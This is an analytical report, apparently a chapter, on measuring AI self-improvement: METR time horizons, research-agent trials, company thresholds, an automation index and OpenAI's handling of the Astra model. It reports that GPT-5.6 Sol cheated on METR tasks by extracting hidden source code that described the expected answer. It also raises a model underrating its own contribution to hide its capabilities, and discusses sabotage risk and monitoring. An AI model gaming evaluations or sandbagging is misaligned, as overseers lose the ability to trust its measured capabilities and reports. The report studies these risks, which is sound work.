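METR has used the measure to argue that a new model is low-risk. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered this in line with the existing trend and judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, including for the risk of automated AI research. This argument gets harder to make as models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the collection.

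### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The new collection raised Opus 4.5's horizon slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes. It also shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

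Like AISI, METR began to run out of tasks that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With so little data on the hardest tasks, the estimates also depend more on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

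GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored such attempts:

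| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the attempts as successes gives a result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

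METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, neither of which suggested that Sol was far ahead of other models. This inference is reasonable, but it would be of little use for a model that broke the trend.

In November, METR published new results that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

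### Research without a score

The horizon is based on tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes it a poor guide to real work. He lists several differences that METR acknowledges. For example, the tasks never involve working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to manage a limited resource.

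Kirgis and colleagues tested models on research that lacks such a clear goal. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the personalities a language model can adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public.

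Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the model's two papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistical problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

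The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on those ideas within ten hours, after disappointing results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found nearly all the same failures.

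Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent, and experiments at NeurIPS suggest that a second committee would reject about half of accepted papers. But these doubts matter most for borderline papers, and neither of these papers was close to being one.

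These results are compatible with Claude's 97% in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where the agents could see from the score whether an idea was working. On the NeurIPS questions, agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong.

METR's November results also include tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

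It's unclear how much this weakness would hold back an AI company. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that its models already do this well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

### A company's own research tasks

Companies can also test models on work their researchers have done. Anthropic went through records of its researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

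These figures make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had decided well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time against poor decisions and 20% against good ones, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The increase from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that models' research judgement is improving.

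OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern who needs help can still be useful, but it shows that the claim is modest.

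The second report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series, from November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

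The October rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The rate was 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

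A curve like METR's, fitted to the two October success rates, would cross 50% at a little over two hours. This rough estimate is less than a tenth of the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this kind of data that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. But the two measures define success differently, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on knowledge that the agent lacks. OpenAI's measure is more relevant to a threshold about replacing researchers, because handling such requests is part of a researcher's job.

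People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of those working on GPT-6.2 Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

In the same report, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is close to the comparison in OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement and suggests that the company's models may already be that useful. However, the sample is small, and stated preferences don't measure how much work gets done. The Critical threshold requires fully automated research. Agents working alone fail at three-quarters of one common kind of programming task, so they are a long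 way from meeting it.

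## Why is self-improvement hard to measure?

Self-improvement is dangerous mainly because of its speed. If AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, new capabilities could appear faster than a company can test for them. A company that wants early warning has to know how fast its research is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI, and benchmarks don't measure either.

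OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set two kinds of threshold, one for how much of a researcher's work AI can do and one for how fast AI progress is moving:

| Company | How much work AI can do | How fast progress is moving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. **Critical:** a superhuman research-scientist agent. | **Critical:** causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. |
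| Anthropic | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost. | Twice the previous rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automation. |
| Google DeepMind | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable total cost. | Progress substantially faster than historical rates because of AI. |

For OpenAI, meeting either of the two Critical conditions is enough. Its example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and a step of that size would have to take just four weeks. Under Anthropic's cost limit, a model that replaced research staff costing $1 billion a year would cross the threshold even if it cost $5 billion. Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially".

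If AI made a company's progress 2.5 times as fast as before, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but it would be only halfway to the speed OpenAI's threshold requires.

Google DeepMind points out that self-improvement is in one way easier to assess than weapons or hacking. An attacker may work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability in those areas, but the company doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own progress as evidence, though it is hard to work out what that progress shows.

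### Faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Anthropic explains its threshold with an example. In an ordinary year, a company might triple the computing power it uses and make its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

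If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms while computing power still triples, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for a total gain of 81-fold (3 × 27 = 81). That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If AI doubled the speed of that work, the algorithms would become nine times as efficient and the total gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of ordinary combined progress.

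Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, because they may use up the easy ideas sooner or have to wait longer for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic warns that doubling inputs "does not necessarily double the rate of progress". An earlier version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers could have taken to mean doubled productivity, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026.

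Measures of output track progress even less closely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. A model can easily write 800 lines for a task that a careful engineer would have done in 100.

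### Bottlenecks limit the gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Take a project that lasts 100 days. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days and is only about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows the overall speed-up for other combinations:

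| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If a fifth of the work still takes as long as before, a company could reach the fivefold pace in OpenAI's threshold only if AI did everything else instantly. This is a good reason to doubt that impressive results on some research tasks mean research as a whole has sped up much.

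By the same arithmetic, though, most of the acceleration would come when AI does nearly all of the work. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% increases the overall speedup from about 2 to 4.8 times, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the speedup from about 17 to 50 times. Several years of modest gains would therefore be weak evidence that the gains will stay modest.

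Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. Once Claude was writing much more code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Letting AI review the code too would speed up research, but it would also remove one of the main points at which a person might notice a mistake or deliberate sabotage. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to remove such bottlenecks, even though they keep people involved.

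Limits on computing power may be harder to overcome than the need for human review. OpenAI's four-week example implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If six of those weeks went on a training run that nobody could shorten, the process would still take six weeks even if the research were instantaneous, a speed-up of 3.3 times. AI agents also need computing power, so running more of them can leave less for experiments.

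The share of research tasks that a model completes doesn't show how tight this limit is, because that depends on whether better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. A good researcher can often learn from a small experiment what a weaker one would learn from a large one, and AI can make training code more efficient. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, as happened with the method that Claude agents developed for Anthropic's project on weak supervisors.

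### Nobody can observe the same company without AI

A biology trial can compare people who use a model with a control group that works without one. An AI company has no such control group for its own research, so it has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. Anthropic gave such an estimate in August 2026, when it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would otherwise, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

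Anthropic's threshold counts a doubled rate of progress only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to a larger staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Automation and these other factors tend to increase together at a successful AI company, so their effects are hard to separate.

METR's time horizons show why it is hard to tell whether faster progress comes from self-improvement. The length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and roughly every 3.6 months by late 2026. The faster trend resembles the acceleration that Anthropic describes, but it began in 2024, when models were still writing very little of the companies' code. New training methods and more computing power are better explanations for its start, although automation may have helped to sustain it since.

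OpenAI's speed condition raises the same question, because the model itself has to cause the faster progress. OpenAI can easily look up how long a generation took in 2024, the baseline year, but it would still have to work out how much of any speed-up since then came from extra staff and computing power.

If a company is worried that testers can't keep up, a new generation of models every four weeks is just as dangerous whatever caused the acceleration. But the cause is important for predicting what happens next, because only acceleration that comes from AI can reinforce itself.

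In a simple model of this feedback, an AI system speeds up research by 20%, and the faster research produces a better system, which adds a further gain. If each extra gain is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 40%. If each is 90% of the one before, the total approaches 200%, and if each is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until some other resource runs out. A company that has seen only the first 20% can't tell which case it is in. Anthropic tries to allow for this in its policy by considering whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

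A company could run a partial experiment by giving its newest model only to some teams, chosen at random. But teams share code and ideas, so those without the model would still benefit from it. Managers would also be reluctant to slow down half of their researchers for several months while competitors moved ahead.

### The clearest sign comes late

OpenAI describes its speed condition as a "lagging indicator". If the company were moving five times as fast as in 2024 and waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, it would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate during the wait. By then, its safeguards might date from several generations earlier.

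Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company *expects* progress to double, which could give earlier warning. The difficulty is that a forecast from a few recent models is very sensitive to how someone analyses them. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it looked for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The answer depended on when it assumed the change had begun:

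| Assumed start of the faster trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The first ratio is just below a doubling and the second is far above it. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure depends heavily on one unusually strong model. Waiting for more models would make the estimate more reliable but delay the warning. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this on one side of the comparison by requiring the fastest earlier rate to come from at least three generations of models.

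OpenAI intends its other Critical condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, as a leading indicator. Such an agent should appear before research speeds up fivefold, but it is harder to recognise than the speedup. Models can already optimise code better than people but still fail to write a publishable paper, so a company could argue for a long time about whether its agent was superhuman.

Companies could also track what goes into research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, recommends publishing evidence that would give earlier signs of progress, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to research. Data on how researchers divide their time would also be useful. If they stopped designing experiments and instead checked experiments that AI had designed,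 the change would be visible long before the next generation of models.

All of these signs may fail to give enough warning. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. The experts disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration was, and some people regard AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* still concludes that automated research is "a potential source of major strategic surprise" and that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for now.

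### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Nobody can observe the company without AI, so an obvious approach is to ask the researchers how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test how well people can judge this. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source software projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

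The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025, with newer tools. The developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped a lot with these tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR decided to change the trial's design because of this problem, which is likely to get worse.

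The 19% figure is not a good estimate of how AI affects researchers' speed in late 2026, because the models are out of date and the developers were fixing software they already understood well. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is more relevant, because there's no obvious reason why better models would make people better at judging their own speed. Control groups are also getting harder to find, since many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for a study.

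The trial is one reason METR was unconvinced by the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "Unlikely", even though most people would consider a 40% risk very serious.

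Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of them never directly answered the question again. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it noted that people may find it harder to report a high risk in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's title and introduction also stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

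METR recommended surveying more employees, wording the questions neutrally and adding an answer option for probabilities below 1%. These changes would remove some sources of bias, but employees would still have to guess what a model could do with tools nobody has built yet. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It based its own judgement substantially on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field.

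METR also objected to the threshold that the survey addressed, because showing that AI cannot replace researchers does not rule out acceleration. If AI ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, no researcher's job would be fully automated, but progress could still become much faster.

In February 2026, Anthropic was using a threshold called AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at the company. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, which AI R&D-4 required only for a model that crossed it. This was sensible because the company prepared for the risk without first having to settle whether the model had crossed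 the threshold. Anthropic replaced the threshold later that month.

### Private records and AI raters

Companies also have records of what their agents do each day, which could be more objective than a survey. To use these records, someone first has to divide AI research into tasks. Economists usually take their tasks from O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs, but Epoch AI considers those tasks much too broad to track the automation of AI research. According to Envisioning, Epoch AI has produced its own list of more than 60 tasks, grouped under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

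Epoch AI also created a scale of automation. Level 0 means that AI contributes nothing to a task, and level 5 means that it does the task with little or no human involvement. In September 2026, Anthropic used this scale to publish its R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. Anthropic examined internal messages and other work records and reached these estimates for August:

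| Level of automation | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Less than collaboration | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | Roughly 65% |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |

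The share at level 4 had been under 1% in February. The rapid rise since then probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic's researchers work, but the scale may exaggerate how sudden it was. If a large group of tasks was just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in the model could have moved them all to level 4 at once.

Converting the index into a speed-up also requires further assumptions. Suppose the shares describe how long the work would take without AI, and that AI makes the work it leads ten times as fast. If collaboration makes tasks 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6. If collaboration makes them twice as fast, the overall speed-up is about 2.2. The results lie on either side of a doubling, and the index doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Even if it did, the figure would describe researchers' productivity, not the rate of progress.

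Anthropic used Claude to help produce the ratings, which is another possible source of error. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, or misread a record that omits the conversation in which a person made the important decision. A model trying to hide its capabilities might also underrate its own contribution. There is no evidence that Claude did this, but the index is meant to warn of systems that plausibly could. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

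People could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing how Claude rated them. If the two sets agreed, outsiders could have more confidence in the rest of Claude's ratings. They would still depend on the company to choose the sample, because the records contain research secrets and staff messages that it can't publish.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could reduce this dependence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give people from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. The evaluators could look at failed projects as well as successful ones, and ask researchers what is missing from the records. They could also check whether companies apply the scale in the same way. If companies apply it differently, a figure of 26% at one and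 40% at another would mean very little.

Anthropic published two other figures with the index. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. The number of agents is a poor measure of speed, because an agent may be doing valuable work or repeating a failed experiment. The safety share is more informative about the danger, since faster research is less worrying if work on oversight speeds up with it. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

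### Has the acceleration begun?

By late 2026, AI was almost certainly speeding up research at the leading companies. Anthropic says so about its own work, and OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. The dispute is about whether this has made AI improve much faster.

The best evidence against a large acceleration is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its leading score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to 1 September 2026, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Mythos Preview had looked like the possible start of a trend two to four times as fast, but the following months did not sustain the roughly 28 points a year that a doubling would have meant. The index has weaknesses, since it depends on benchmarks that may become too easy or appear in training data. It would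 still be surprising if capabilities had been improving twice as fast for a year and the index's rate of increase had barely changed.

The writer Ramez Naam similarly argued in September 2026 that agents' success on OpenAI's real research tasks had been roughly flat, even while benchmark scores rose. OpenAI's November figures weaken that claim, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. Better delegation may explain part of the increase, but it would also make the researchers more productive. The evidence better supports Naam's broader point that benchmark scores improve faster than agents' ability to do useful research.

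In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His claim is partly compatible with Naam's view. Claude plainly helps to build later versions of Claude, which is enough for a feedback loop to exist. Naam questions whether the loop is strong enough to show up in the results, where it is not yet clearly visible. Amodei knows much more than outsiders about what happens inside an AI company, but he made the claim while arguing for slower development, and it also makes his company's product sound very powerful.

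Anthropic's formal assessment was more cautious. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction, partly because its best tests of research tasks were saturated. It therefore had to rely more on judgement while the level of risk was becoming less clear.

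The evidence suggests that Anthropic had not crossed the speed part of its threshold by September, and that OpenAI was far from a fivefold pace. It is less clear whether OpenAI had reached its High threshold, because its researchers strongly preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer. METR's trial gives reason to distrust such self-reports, but the developers in that trial misjudged a modest effect, and a preference this strong probably reflects some real benefit.

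The lack of visible acceleration so far is weak evidence about 2028. In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that the length of tasks models can complete will keep growing at its recent rate, and those tasks may not represent real research well. But if the extrapolations are even roughly right, the share of work that still needs people could shrink quickly, and Amdahl's law predicts the largest gains when that share is small.

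The next year of results should narrow the disagreement. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 28 points by September 2027 while computing power grew at its usual rate and companies hired no faster than before, automation would be the most likely explanation. If the index rose by only 15 points and AI was leading most of the work at Anthropic by then, that would suggest that computing power or human judgement was limiting progress much more than the speed of research.

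## What happens when a model reaches a threshold?

Testers and advisers can recommend what to do about a model that reaches a threshold, but at OpenAI and Anthropic senior executives decide. The companies' frameworks then require them to add safeguards, publish their reasoning or, in one case, stop developing the model.

### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The group can recommend releasing a model, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose different conditions for release. Under OpenAI's framework, the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can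 review that decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different one.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then approve the report and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic normally informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards, but both must approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

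Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. A corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before the model's general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated research.

The executives who make these decisions are also responsible for revenue, so it matters who else can see their reasoning. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation. None of these employees can block a release, but a weak argument is harder to defend when many well-informed colleagues have read it.

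### What each threshold requires

OpenAI and Anthropic attach these duties to their thresholds:

| Threshold | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Meet its High standard for security, and for safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
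| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Meet its High standard for security |
| OpenAI, Critical in any category | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users and security for the weights |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats |
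| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |

Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. For novel weapons, for example, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It uses these recommendations to guide its own plans but does not promise to meet them if its rivals don't.

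Besides securing the weights, OpenAI uses refusals, monitoring and access limits to stop malicious users. To guard against a misaligned model, the company trains the model to respect instructions and human values, oversees the model's actions, and restricts what the model can access.

OpenAI used to test safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards on. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A model that fails a biology test because it refuses to answer may still help someone who phrases the question differently, so its low score is weak evidence of how well the refusals work.

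### How OpenAI handled Astra

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's rule for the Critical threshold. When OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, none of its models had reached that level, and it expected to update the framework before one did.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that when OpenAI first warned about the model, on 7 August 2026, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

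OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had played no part. After the breach it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate its systems better and expand monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. The sequence from August onwards was:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework says |
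|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical and paused some work on it | A model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
| 18 August | Announced that it was rewriting the framework | OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | Development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI has specified the standards |
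| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release |
| 3 September | Began the rollout with a limited set of organisations | The same requirement applies |

By the time of the designation, OpenAI had strengthened each type of safeguard. In tests where people or programs tried to get the model to provide forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra responds more cautiously to accounts that OpenAI considers riskier. Other programs check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised, even when the user has done nothing wrong. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

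### Did the rules work?

There is a good case that they did. OpenAI had described the danger 16 months earlier, and it acted on a suspicion 25 days before it concluded that Astra was Critical. The response was also expensive. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, and the delay held up a valuable product in a competitive market. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. If OpenAI had treated its framework as publicity, it could have argued for months about the meaning of "hardened".

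There is also a strong case that the framework was out of date. It contains several pages of security controls and example safeguards for High, but none for Critical. In September, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious use and quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model. It did not publish how well they had to perform to succeed. Astra's refusals failed in 8.5% of those tests, before any other safeguard was applied, and without a published standard readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted 20%.

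The order of events also meant that the halt never visibly applied. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it designated Astra Critical, and it announced the designation together with its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough. Some work on Astra had continued throughout. The two-week training pause was a reaction to the breach, so an accident affected the pace of development at least as much as the threshold did.

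OpenAI can fairly reply that it restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The rule requires the company to specify a standard, but does not require it to publish the standard or have anyone else approve it. OpenAI may well have followed the rule exactly, but a less careful company could satisfy the same wording by quickly writing down a weak standard.

OpenAI's managers therefore deserve more credit for the response than the rule does. They took the warning seriously, and did so again when they held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in the year. A rule would constrain less cautious managers only if the company had to publish the Critical standard and show compliance with it before restarting work.

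### Clauses about competitors

A company that delays a model may fall behind a rival with weaker safeguards, and the delay may not make the world any safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this problem in their policies.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

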